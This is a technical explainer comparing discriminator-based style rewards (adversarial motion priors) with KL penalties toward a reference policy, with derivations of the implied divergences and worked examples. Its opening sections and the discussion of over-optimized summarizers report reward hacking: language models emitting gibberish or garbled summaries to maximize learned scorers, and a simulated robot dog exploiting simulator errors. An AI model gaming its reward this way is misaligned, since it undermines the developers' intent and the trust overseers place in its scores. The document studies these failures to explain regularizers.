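# Discriminator style rewards as regularizers, compared with KL penalties toward a reference policy

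## What are a style reward and a KL penalty, and what is each for?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a formula or a second program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score rarely covers everything its designers care about, so training can produce behaviour that scores well but that they don't want. Many researchers therefore add a second term, a regularizer, which favours behaviour close to what people already find acceptable. Animators and roboticists often use a style reward, which comes from a neural network trained to tell the system's motion from recorded motion. Developers of language models usually use a KL penalty, which lowers the score when the probabilities the system gives to each piece of text move away from those of a fixed reference model.

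Without such a term, a policy can learn a task but move unnaturally. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom on tasks such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. A version trained only on the task score, without motion recordings, did the tasks about as well as the versions that had recordings, but its movements were far less lifelike.

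In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot dog with a reward only for matching a commanded velocity. It learned to move by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. The reward shrinks exponentially as the gap between commanded and measured velocity grows, and it has no term for how the feet move. At a commanded speed of 0.4 metres per second, the dog averaged 0.42, with a cost of transport (power divided by weight times speed) of 14.0. A dog trained with a style reward as well was less accurate, averaging 0.36 metres per second, but its cost of transport was only 1.07. Only the policy trained with the style reward could be used on a real robot, because the other would probably have broken it.

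Language models fail in a similar way when they are trained only to maximise a learned scorer's output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a model to continue book excerpts, using a classifier that recognises positive product reviews as the reward. Without a regularizer, the model continued three quite different excerpts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave this model's output a mean score of +8.0, equivalent to 99.97 per cent confidence that the text is positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, only made the gibberish more varied.

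### Policy, return and occupancy

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For the humanoid, the state describes the positions and velocities of the body parts, and the action sets target angles for the joints thirty times a second. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

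A reward is the number that the system receives for a step. The return adds up the rewards over a whole run, and usually shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ a little below one:

return = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the policy's choices and in the environment. In language-model work, the reward often arrives only once, when the text is complete, and there is no discounting.

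The occupancy measure needs a little more explanation, and much of the comparison between the two regularizers turns on it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The sum counts how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and the factor in front gives the share of those visits on which it takes action a. So the occupancy measure records which states a policy visits and what it does there, whereas the policy only specifies what it would do in each state. Two policies can differ slightly in every state and still have very different occupancy measures. For example, a walker that leans slightly too far forward at each step may be on the ground by the tenth, in states that a good walker never visits.

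Expected return is the sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's reward times its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward on states and actions. Ho and Ermon also use an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches an expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert.

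### The style reward

Adversarial motion priors (AMP), the method of Peng and colleagues, split the reward in two:

r = w_G r_G + w_S r_S

The task reward r_G specifies what the character should achieve, such as reaching a target or keeping a speed. The style reward r_S specifies how the character should move, and it does not depend on the goal. The weights w_G and w_S set the balance between the two rewards. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 on all their tasks, while Escontrela and colleagues set w_S to 0.65 and w_G to 0.35.

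The style reward comes from a discriminator, a network that takes in a state transition (the body's state at one moment and at the next) and puts out a single number D. Training pushes D toward +1 on transitions from the motion clips and toward −1 on transitions from the policy, by minimizing

average over data of (D − 1)² + average over policy of (D + 1)²

together with a further term that steadies the training. A simple formula then turns D into a reward:

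r_S = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²]

A transition that the discriminator D scores at +1, as typical of the recordings, gets the full reward of 1. When D cannot distinguish the two sources, its score is near 0 and the reward is about 0.75. The formula is symmetrical around +1, so a score of 2 also gives 0.75. The reward falls to 0 at a score of −1 and is clipped at zero, so all lower scores also give 0.

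The discriminator's inputs matter a good deal. Peng and colleagues gave it the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, but no information about the task. When they removed the velocities, a character being trained to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. For some motions, the network evidently could not infer velocity well enough from consecutive poses, even though they should contain enough information to do so.

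The policy and the discriminator train in alternation:

1. The current policy controls the character for a batch of runs, each starting from a pose drawn at random from the clips.
2. The discriminator scores every transition in those runs, and the program converts each score into a style reward and adds the weighted task reward.
3. The discriminator takes several training steps on a mixture of recorded transitions and transitions from the policy's present and past runs.
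4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy toward higher combined return.
5. The cycle starts again with the new policy and the new discriminator.

Peng and colleagues needed 100 to 300 million samples to train each policy, which took roughly 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. The discriminator keeps training during this time, so the same movement can earn a different style reward an hour later.

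The scheme is based on generative adversarial imitation learning. Ho and Ermon trained a discriminator to distinguish an expert's state-action pairs from the policy's and used it as the only training signal, which moved the policy's occupancy measure toward the expert's. Peng and colleagues added a task reward. They also replaced state-action pairs with state transitions, as *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) had done, because motion clips show poses but not the actions that produced them.

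The policy doesn't have to copy whole clips, because the discriminator only scores whether each short transition resembles those in the clips. The policy can combine transitions as the task requires. With 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight people, the humanoid changed gait by itself as the target speed rose, walking at about 1 metre per second and sprinting at about 4.5. After the researchers added clips of people getting up from the floor, a character that fell forward would tuck into a roll to get up faster, a move that appears in none of the clips. A reward for tracking one clip pose by pose would have discouraged that roll.

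### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref that both answer a prompt x with a text y, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over texts y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy concentrates on texts that the reference finds unlikely. A policy that always gives one particular answer, to which the reference gave a chance of one in a hundred, has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). KL-regularized training then maximizes

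expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price per nat. Suppose the reference would produce some nonsense string with probability e^−150. At β = 0.1 a policy that always writes it pays 15 points, and a score of +8 from a sentiment classifier no longer covers the cost.

In this setting the best possible policy has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues use as a yardstick for their trained ones:

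π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's relative probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's reward. One extra point of reward multiplies that relative probability by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A text that the reference could never produce stays at zero probability whatever its reward. So β controls how much the reward can reorder the texts the reference could produce, and when β is small, the reward can reorder almost all of them.

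The KL penalty predates today's language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its task reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Jaques and colleagues, applied KL control to sequence generation. It used a model already trained on example sequences as the prior and maximized expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from that model. Multiplying this objective by c gives the formula above, with c in place of β.

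Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with a reward learned from human preferences. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained against the reward model with the original language model as reference. Runs with the same β could end at very different KL divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and let β vary to meet it. The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vividly descriptive text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalty to train summarizers of Reddit posts, with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries as the reference. A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives the objective in this form, and notes that implementations usually apply the penalty at each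 token and the reward model's score at the end of the text.

### Two jobs for one term

People add a style reward or a KL penalty for two reasons that are easily confused. They may want natural behaviour for its own sake, which the main reward does not measure. Or the main reward may be a learned estimate that is accurate only for behaviour like its training examples, so they use the regularizer to keep the policy close to such behaviour.

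Ziegler and colleagues claim both for their penalty. It stops the policy from leaving the range where the reward model is valid. In the two style tasks it is also part of the definition of the task, because the labelers judged only how happy or how descriptive a continuation was, and the penalty had to supply the coherence and the relevance. Stiennon and colleagues give the trust reason and drop the other, presumably because their labelers judged the quality of the whole summary, so that coherence was already in the reward. (Both papers add that the term keeps outputs varied, but the gibberish that came out of the entropy bonus suggests that variety alone does not get one very far.)

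There is direct evidence that the second job is necessary. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Mild optimization improved the summaries, but past a certain point people liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One policy trained with a very weak penalty summarized a post about a broken fridge with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The rest of the summary was similarly garbled, though the post's topic was still recognizable.

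If the reward model were perfect, the penalty's second job, guarding against the reward model's errors, would disappear, and the penalty would only hold the policy back from improvements. Those improvements can be large. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward-trained policy won 61 per cent of comparisons with the human-written summaries, while a purely supervised model ten times its size won 43 per cent. A policy tied tightly to its supervised starting point would be unlikely to make that gain. Another way to guard against reward model errors is to keep collecting human judgments on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues found that this mattered for summaries but not for the style tasks. The new labels don't help with the first job, keeping the text natural, unless the labelers are asked about naturalness.

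AMP was built for the first job. The task reward in animation is usually calculated directly from the character's position or velocity, so there is no learned scorer to exploit. With the robot dog, though, Escontrela and colleagues attribute the vibrating gait partly to errors in the simulator's physics, which the policy had exploited. A simulator, like a reward model, is reliable over some range of behaviour and wrong outside it. The dog that moved like the German Shepherd in its 4.5 seconds of reference data also walked on real ground, so the style reward seems to have done something close to the second job, though no one designed it for that.

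The KL penalty on a given text can be calculated directly from the probabilities of two models. But the style reward is the output of a trained network, so a policy could in principle exploit that network's errors, just as Ziegler and colleagues' model exploited the sentiment classifier.

Both the style reward and the KL penalty lower the reward for behaviour that is common under the policy and rare in the reference. The KL penalty makes this comparison explicitly, as the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. For a language model, it compares the choice of each token given the text so far. The style reward compares transitions over a whole run, so it also covers which states the policy visits. Its formula contains no probabilities, but a network that separates two sets of samples well must respond to how much more common a transition is in one set than in the other, which is the same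 kind of ratio. So the two may be one method, with different formulas applied to the ratio.

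## Is a style reward a divergence penalty in disguise?

A style reward acts as a divergence penalty if the discriminator is optimal. The discriminator's output then depends only on the density ratio t = p/q, where p is how likely a behaviour is under the policy and q is how likely it is in the reference. Any reward that falls as t rises works as a penalty on some measure of the difference between the two distributions. But these measures vary greatly in how heavily they penalize departures from the reference, and the one behind AMP's formula penalizes them far less than KL does.

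The argument rests on three assumptions. The policy makes a single choice among a set of behaviours, so there is no sequence of states. Samples from p and q are unlimited. The discriminator is optimal for the current policy before each small policy update. Real training satisfies none of these exactly, but they let us work out what the formulas imply before accounting for errors.

### What a perfect discriminator puts out

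AMP trains its discriminator toward +1 on recorded transitions and −1 on the policy's. In the total loss, a behaviour with probabilities p and q contributes

q (D − 1)² + p (D + 1)²

A network with enough capacity can set D separately for every behaviour, so it minimizes the total by minimizing each contribution. The derivative is zero when q(D − 1) + p(D + 1) = 0, which gives

D* = (q − p) / (q + p) = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

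*Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced this loss for image generators and derived the same result for arbitrary labels. D* is 0 for a behaviour equally common in both sources. If the policy does it three times as often as the reference, D* is −0.5, and at 99 times as often it is −0.98.

The older kind of discriminator puts out a probability between 0 and 1 and maximizes q log D + p log(1 − D). The same calculation, which is the first proposition of *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), gives

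D* = q / (p + q) = 1 / (1 + t)

This is the probability that an example came from the reference, assuming both sources were equally likely beforehand. The two discriminators carry the same information, since doubling the second's output and subtracting 1 gives the first's.

### The reward as a function of t

The simplest case uses the probability-type discriminator and the reward log D − log(1 − D). At the optimum D is q/(p + q) and 1 − D is p/(p + q), so the reward is log(q/p), or −log t. Its average over the policy's own behaviour is

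Σ p × (−log(p/q)) = −KL(p ‖ q)

This is exactly the KL penalty. A policy trained on w_G r_G + w_S (−log t) therefore maximizes, up to a factor of w_G,

average task reward − (w_S / w_G) KL(p ‖ q)

and the ratio of the weights, w_S/w_G, plays the part of β. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give this derivation for state-action pairs. *Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for reinforcement learning, uses the same reward for states alone, as the log probability of a state under the target minus its log probability under the policy.

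The reward log D − log(1 − D) comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). With an ordinary discriminator, using this reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the state-action distributions. The original AIRL, however, builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator's formula, and *f-IRL* (2020) argues that this version does not minimize that divergence.

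The literature gives two different rewards for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon on which AMP builds. Peng and colleagues write the reward as −log(1 − D), which at the optimum equals log(1 + 1/t). Ghasemipour and colleagues write it as log D, which at the optimum equals −log(1 + t). Both fall as t rises, and when the distributions match, the first is 0.69 and the second is −0.69. The two are nearly interchangeable when imitation is the only goal, but they behave very differently when a task reward is added, because as t grows the first levels off at zero and the second keeps falling.

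For AMP's reward, put D* = (1 − t)/(1 + t) into the formula 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)². Since D* − 1 = −2t/(1 + t), the result is

r_S = 1 − (t / (1 + t))²

The fraction t/(1 + t) equals p/(p + q), the probability that an example from an even mixture of policy and reference data came from the policy. AMP's style reward is one minus the square of that probability. The reward is 0.94 for a behaviour that the policy does a third as often as the reference, 0.75 at a perfect match, 0.44 at three times as often, 0.02 at 99 times, and 0 for a behaviour that never occurs in the reference. The clipping at zero has no effect here, because a perfect discriminator's output stays between −1 and +1.

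It also follows that 0.75 is the highest average style reward a policy can get from an optimal discriminator. A behaviour earns more than 0.75 only if the policy does it less often than the reference does. The policy must then do other behaviours more often than the reference, and the reward it loses on those outweighs the gain. If the style reward averages more than 0.75 over a long stretch of training, the discriminator is some way from its optimum.

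### Which divergence does the policy follow?

An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q f(p/q)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL(p ‖ q), f(t) is t log t. If the policy raises the probability of one behaviour slightly, the divergence changes at the rate f′(t), the slope of f at that behaviour's density ratio. So f′(t) is the marginal cost of doing the behaviour a little more often. (Adding a constant to f′ makes no difference, because probabilities sum to one and the policy can only raise one by lowering others.)

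The discriminator stays fixed during a policy step, so the style reward acts as an ordinary score for each behaviour. If that score is −f′(t) plus a constant, the step follows the negative gradient of D_f. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues use this relation in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) to classify existing methods by divergence. The reward −log t corresponds to KL(p ‖ q), and log(1 + 1/t) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the even mixture of the two.

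The relation also works in reverse. Any reward that falls as t rises corresponds to some f-divergence, because the negative of that reward rises with t and is therefore the slope of a convex function. The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues discovered by automated search, ½ sigmoid(x)(tanh x + 1) with x = −log t, falls steadily as t rises. By their own derivation, then, it seems to correspond to an f-divergence, even if nobody has named it, although they say it does not correspond to a valid one.

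For AMP the marginal cost is

f′(t) = (t / (1 + t))²

and integrating gives

f(t) = t − 2 log(1 + t) − 1/(1 + t) + 2 log 2 − ½

This f is convex, since its second derivative, 2t/(1 + t)³, is never negative. The divergence has no common name either, but it can be written with familiar ones. If m is the even mixture of p and q, it equals

2 KL(q ‖ m) − ½ χ²(q ‖ m)

where χ²(q ‖ m) is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, Σ (q − m)²/m. It is zero when p = q, and about 0.89 when the two distributions have no behaviour in common. Since it can't go higher, the whole cost of leaving the reference never exceeds 0.89 w_S.

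### The chi-squared claim

Peng and colleagues instead describe their loss as minimizing the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the transitions in the dataset and those of the policy, a result they attribute to Mao and colleagues. A chi-squared penalty in the ordinary sense is harsher than KL. Its f is (t − 1)², so its derivative, 2(t − 1), grows linearly with t, while KL's grows only logarithmically. A policy under such a penalty would stay very close to its reference.

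Mao and colleagues' proof involves three numbers: the label a for generated examples, the label b for real ones, and the target c that the generator is trained to make the discriminator output. The theorem requires b − a = 2 and b − c = 1. With AMP's labels of −1 and +1, the target would have to be 0. But AMP's reward peaks at D = 1, so its target equals the label for real data and b − c = 0. Mao and colleagues also suggest setting c = b to make samples look as real as possible, but they prove nothing about it.

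This first gap is easy to close. The quantity in the proof is Σ (p + q)(D* − c)². With c = 0 it equals Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), and with c = 1 it equals the same sum plus 2. Adding a constant doesn't move the minimum, so AMP's target is as good as the midpoint in the theorem's sense.

A larger problem is that Peng and colleagues' sentence omits the mixture. The theorem gives a chi-squared divergence between p + q and 2p, where p is the policy's probability of a behaviour and q is the reference's. The ordinary chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference, Σ (p − q)²/q, is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a behaviour that has none under the reference. The theorem's divergence is Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), so such a behaviour adds only p, and the total never exceeds 2.

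KL(p ‖ q) forces p toward zero wherever q is near zero. In *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2017) connect this zero-forcing with a common failure in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture, and they count it as an advantage that their own divergence lacks the property. For someone who wants a penalty to keep a policy near its reference, though, zero-forcing is the main attraction.

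The proof's method is also a problem because it inserts the optimal discriminator before examining how the result depends on the generator. D therefore changes along with p, whereas in a policy step D stays fixed. The two approaches agree when the policy's gain is exactly the discriminator's loss, as with the reward −log(1 − D), but this isn't true of the least-squares game. With D fixed, AMP's policy follows the divergence worked out above, with f′(t) = (t/(1 + t))², rather than the theorem's chi-squared.

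The midpoint target would do even worse as a reinforcement-learning reward. Suppose the reference contains two behaviours equally often and the policy does the first 60 per cent of the time. The outputs D* are −0.09 and +0.11, so a reward of −D² gives −0.008 to the first behaviour and −0.012 to the second. Training would then make the first behaviour more common until the policy did nothing else. Image generators don't have this problem because the discriminator's gradient gives the direction in which to change each picture so that its score moves toward the target, whereas a policy update can only make a scored behaviour more or less frequent. The midpoint does well on images. Mao and colleagues' 2016 paper reports similar results for both targets, and the 2017 paper reports a better image-quality score for the midpoint on all four datasets. Peng and colleagues therefore had good reason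 to choose D = 1, although the theorem they cite doesn't cover that choice.

A reward that followed the theorem's divergence exactly would be (D + 1)²/4, which equals 1/(1 + t)² at the optimum. It also cannot fall below zero, and in the example below it restrains the policy even less than AMP's reward does. On any of these readings, the claim that AMP minimizes a chi-squared divergence does not guarantee that the policy will stay where the reference has data.

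### The cost of leaving the reference

When a task reward is added to the style reward, the policy settles at a point where shifting probability from one behaviour to another would not increase the combined reward. All the behaviours it still uses then have the same combined reward, and any behaviour it no longer uses would have at most that reward.

For the log-ratio reward, this means that w_G r_G − w_S log t has the same value for every behaviour. Solving for p, with β = w_S/w_G and r for the task reward, gives

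p(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ q exp(r/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the ideal policy that Ziegler and colleagues used as a yardstick, often called an exponential tilt of the reference. It puts nothing on behaviour outside the reference, and it never entirely gives up anything the reference does. The marginal cost grows like log t, so each tenfold increase in a behaviour's density ratio costs another 2.3 β, without end.

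AMP's marginal penalty for leaving the reference approaches w_S but never exceeds it. A behaviour that never appears in the reference earns no style reward, so its combined reward is w_G r_G however often the policy does it. A reference behaviour that the policy has completely given up would earn w_G times its own task reward, plus the full style reward w_S. The behaviour outside the reference therefore takes over completely if its task reward exceeds that of every reference behaviour by at least w_S/w_G. Under a KL penalty, the same ratio is the task reward needed to offset each nat of divergence.

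An example with three behaviours shows how different the results can be. The first makes up 0.6 of the reference and has a task reward of 0.2. The second makes up 0.399 and has a task reward of 0.5. The third makes up only 0.001 but earns the full task reward of 1.0. It might resemble the vibrating gait of Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog, which is very rare in natural motion but scores very well on the task reward.

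With w_G = w_S = 0.5, the AMP policy settles at shares of about 0.285, 0.696 and 0.019. The density ratios are 0.48, 1.74 and 19.3, the style rewards are 0.896, 0.596 and 0.096, and the combined reward comes to 0.548 for each behaviour:

- first: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.896
- second: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.596
- third: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.096

The third behaviour is 19 times as common as in the reference but still rare. The KL penalty with β = 1 gives the three behaviours probabilities of 0.526, 0.472 and 0.002.

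Let w_G be 0.7 and w_S be 0.3. Under AMP, the policy ends up always choosing the third behaviour. That behaviour's style reward is then only 0.002, but its combined reward is 0.701. With the full style reward, the second behaviour would earn 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 and the first 0.44, so switching to either would lower the reward. The KL penalty with the same ratio of weights (β = 0.43) gives the three behaviours probabilities of 0.426, 0.570 and 0.005. For the third to reach a probability of one half under KL, the task weight would have to be about twelve times the style weight.

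The share of the third behaviour under each kind of reward, with w_G given first, is as follows.

| Reward | As a function of t | Limit as t grows | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pearson chi-squared | 2(1 − t) | no lower limit | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| log D − log(1 − D), i.e. KL | −log t | no lower limit | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| log D | −log(1 + t) | no lower limit | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.82% |
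| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + 1/t) | 0 | 1.8% | 39% | 71% |
| AMP | 1 − (t/(1 + t))² | 0 | 1.9% | 61% | 100% |

The third behaviour stays below 1 per cent of the policy under every reward without a lower limit. Under the other two, its share grows from about 2 per cent to a large fraction as the task weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The reward (D + 1)²/4, which follows the theorem's version of chi-squared, produces a share of 76 per cent even at equal weights. The two GAIL rewards have similar formulas, but the third behaviour's share ends at 0.8 per cent under one and 71 per cent under the other.

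Suppose instead that the third behaviour never occurs in the reference, and its probability of 0.001 goes to the second. A KL penalty keeps it at zero for any β. AMP also keeps it at zero when the task and style weights are equal, because it would earn 0.5 while the other two earn 0.546. With a task weight of 0.6 and a style weight of 0.4, the policy chooses it 60 per cent of the time, and at 0.7 and 0.3 the policy always chooses it. So an AMP policy may well stay within the reference's support, but that depends on the weights and on how much task reward is available outside it.

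The two rewards also have different effects on reference behaviour that the task doesn't favour. The first behaviour makes up 60 per cent of the reference, but at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the AMP policy stops doing it entirely, while the KL-penalized policy still does it 49 per cent of the time. AMP's style reward for a behaviour is at most 1, however rarely the policy does it, whereas a log-ratio reward would grow without limit as the behaviour's share shrank. Dropping behaviours may be useful in animation, where the dataset can hold many kinds of movement that a given task doesn't need, but it means that AMP's style reward doesn't guarantee variety.

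The style reward is capped at 1. If the task reward also runs from 0 to 1 and the two have equal weights, the task reward can make up for losing the whole style reward only by rising by 1. This requires a behaviour with a perfect task score when everything in the reference scores zero. Peng and colleagues used equal weights, so the example does not undermine their results, but it suggests that those results depend more on the weights than they would under an exact KL penalty.

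### Does the choice of divergence matter in practice?

All of these divergences reach their minimum of zero at p = q, so when imitation is the only goal, the choice of f affects only how the policy gets there. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared KL(p ‖ q) with KL(q ‖ p), which weights the differences by the reference's probabilities, on four simulated walking and running tasks. With 32 demonstrations, the two methods scored 8347 and 8302 respectively on one task, and 3425 and 3428 on another. KL(q ‖ p) did somewhat better on the other two, but the researchers report that either method could score higher with enough tuning.

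With a task reward, the policy no longer settles at p = q, and its distance from q depends on f. Most of the evidence comes from pure imitation, which has no task reward and so can't show this effect. Even in pure imitation, the policy may be unable to match the reference. For example, Peng and colleagues note that a simulated character may be physically unable to reproduce transitions recorded from a human actor. Some mismatch then remains whatever the reward weights, and f determines how the policy distributes that mismatch across movements.

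The same point applies to longer runs, where p and q are the frequencies of transitions over a whole run. The expected return is an average of rewards under those frequencies, so the condition on marginal penalties has the same form. But the policy can't set each frequency separately, because it must pass through other states to reach a high-reward one, and the physics determines which states those are. The three-behaviour example therefore shows the direction of the effect and its rough size, but shouldn't be used to choose weights for a walking robot.

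Capped rewards are used for reasons to do with training, even though a policy can easily give one up in exchange for a larger task reward. Peng and colleagues scaled and clipped theirs to lie between 0 and 1 because that was common practice in reinforcement learning. Chirra and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had a language model propose reward formulas, trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a small arcade game, and kept those whose policies ended up closest to the expert. The best was the formula mentioned earlier, which also runs from 0 to 1. On that game it reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20 per cent compared with −log(1 − D), the best of the standard rewards. It also did better on average in games and simulated robots not used in the search. Chirra and colleagues hypothesize that the cap is part of the reason.

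The uncapped log-ratio reward did poorly on the arcade games. Chirra and colleagues suspect that because the reward is negative most of the time, an agent can improve its total by ending the game early. That would follow from the formula, because the average log-ratio reward is −KL, which is never above zero, so surviving another step usually lowers the total. A simulated walker with this reward could improve its total by falling over, whereas a reward between 0 and 1 always favors staying upright.

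The cap on a style reward makes it easy to train with but also limits how strongly it can restrain the policy. Adversarial training doesn't require the cap. A designer who wants the KL penalty's behaviour can use the same discriminator with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, at the risk of very large negative rewards and episodes ending early.

### What remains different

Even then, a discriminator on transitions would differ from the KL penalty on a language model because it also compares the states that the policy reaches. It must also estimate the ratio from samples, whereas the KL penalty uses known probabilities.

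The discriminator's estimate is weakest for movements that are rare or absent in the reference data, where restraining the policy matters most. Peng and colleagues used 434 seconds of locomotion data, or about 13,000 transitions at the policy's rate of thirty steps a second. A natural movement that makes up one transition in 50,000 would probably not appear among them. The discriminator could not then distinguish it from a movement that no person ever makes, though a log-ratio reward should give the first a finite penalty and the second an infinite one. This matters less for AMP's reward, which is close to zero in both cases.

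Working from samples also has the advantage that the reference can be anything that yields examples, such as a set of motion clips. A KL penalty requires a reference model that can assign a probability to whatever the policy does, which motion clips cannot do. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to trace a sine wave on an imaginary cylinder without any recorded motion, using points generated by a short Python script as the reference.

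If the discriminator were perfect, the policy also couldn't learn from the style reward. Body positions and velocities vary continuously, so a simulated character will almost never reproduce a recorded transition exactly. A perfect discriminator would therefore output −1 for everything the policy did, and the style reward would be zero even for the movements closest to the recordings. Peng and colleagues add a term to the discriminator's loss that penalizes steep changes in its output around the recorded examples, and they found it crucial for good results. In practice, AMP depends on a discriminator that falls well short of the optimum assumed here.

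## Does a style reward only guide learning, or does it change the goal?

At constant weight, style rewards and KL penalties both generally change which policy is best. Roboticists often call any extra reward term "shaping", which suggests that it only helps the policy learn the task. But neither term is shaping in the strict sense, which requires that the extra reward provably leave the best policy unchanged. Designers want this change when the task reward leaves out naturalness, but it's a drawback when the term is only there to speed up learning.

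### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any reward without changing the optimal policy. Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, such as its closeness to a target. The proof takes two lines:

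Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + …

= −Φ(s_0)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This assumes that the run never ends and Φ is bounded, or that the run ends in a state with potential zero. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

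Extra rewards that are not potential differences can teach the wrong behavior. In one well-known case, a learner on a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted as much reward for moving away from the goal as it added for moving toward it, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential differences are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In a particular environment, other additions may preserve it too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

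### Why neither regularizer has this form

A potential-based reward gives every policy the same discounted total from a given start, but AMP's style reward does not. Suppose the discriminator is fixed, γ is 0.99, and the run is endless. A policy whose transitions all score D = 0 collects 0.75 per step, for a discounted total of 75, while a policy whose transitions all score D = −1 collects nothing. No potential-based reward could produce that difference. The discriminator changes during training, but that does not make the style reward potential-based. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to potentials that vary over time, but the reward must still be a difference of potentials.

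Part of the KL penalty has the form of potential-based shaping. If the potential of a partial text is the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, each new token changes the potential by that token's log-probability under the reference. This half of the penalty is therefore a potential difference with γ = 1. But the final potential, log π_ref(y|x), does not cancel. It differs from one finished text to another and provides all of the pull toward the reference. The other half of the penalty, β log π(y|x), depends on the policy itself and acts as a bonus for variety.

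A small example shows that a KL penalty changes which policy is best. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A, with reward 0, 90 per cent of the time and answer B, with reward 1, 10 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives B. With a penalty weight of β = 1, it gives B only 23 per cent of the time. Any positive β changes the best policy, because some probability always stays on A.

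AMP's style reward is bounded, so a small enough style weight may leave the optimum unchanged, as in the earlier three-behaviour example at a task weight of 0.7.

Peng and colleagues found evidence that the style reward changed the goal when it was weighted equally with the task reward. They trained a humanoid to match target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, using different sets of motion clips. On a scale from 0 to 1, the task return was 0.90 with the full set of walking, jogging and running clips, 0.63 with only running clips, and 0.46 with only walking clips. The policies trained on walking clips never ran, even when the target speed required it. The humanoid could clearly reach those speeds, and a policy trained without clips did about as well at the task as the one trained on the full set. If the style reward had only guided learning, the final returns should have been much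 closer together, unless the walking policies had got stuck during training.

A penalty for leaving the reference does not move the optimum if the reference is already optimal for the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) analyses an objective that subtracts λ times a divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and a demonstrator. With a perfect demonstrator, the same policy maximizes the return and minimizes the divergence. With an imperfect one, the two terms can conflict, and training can settle on a policy with a lower return than the best available. Motion clips are nearly always imperfect in this sense, because the actor wasn't trying to maximize the character's task reward.

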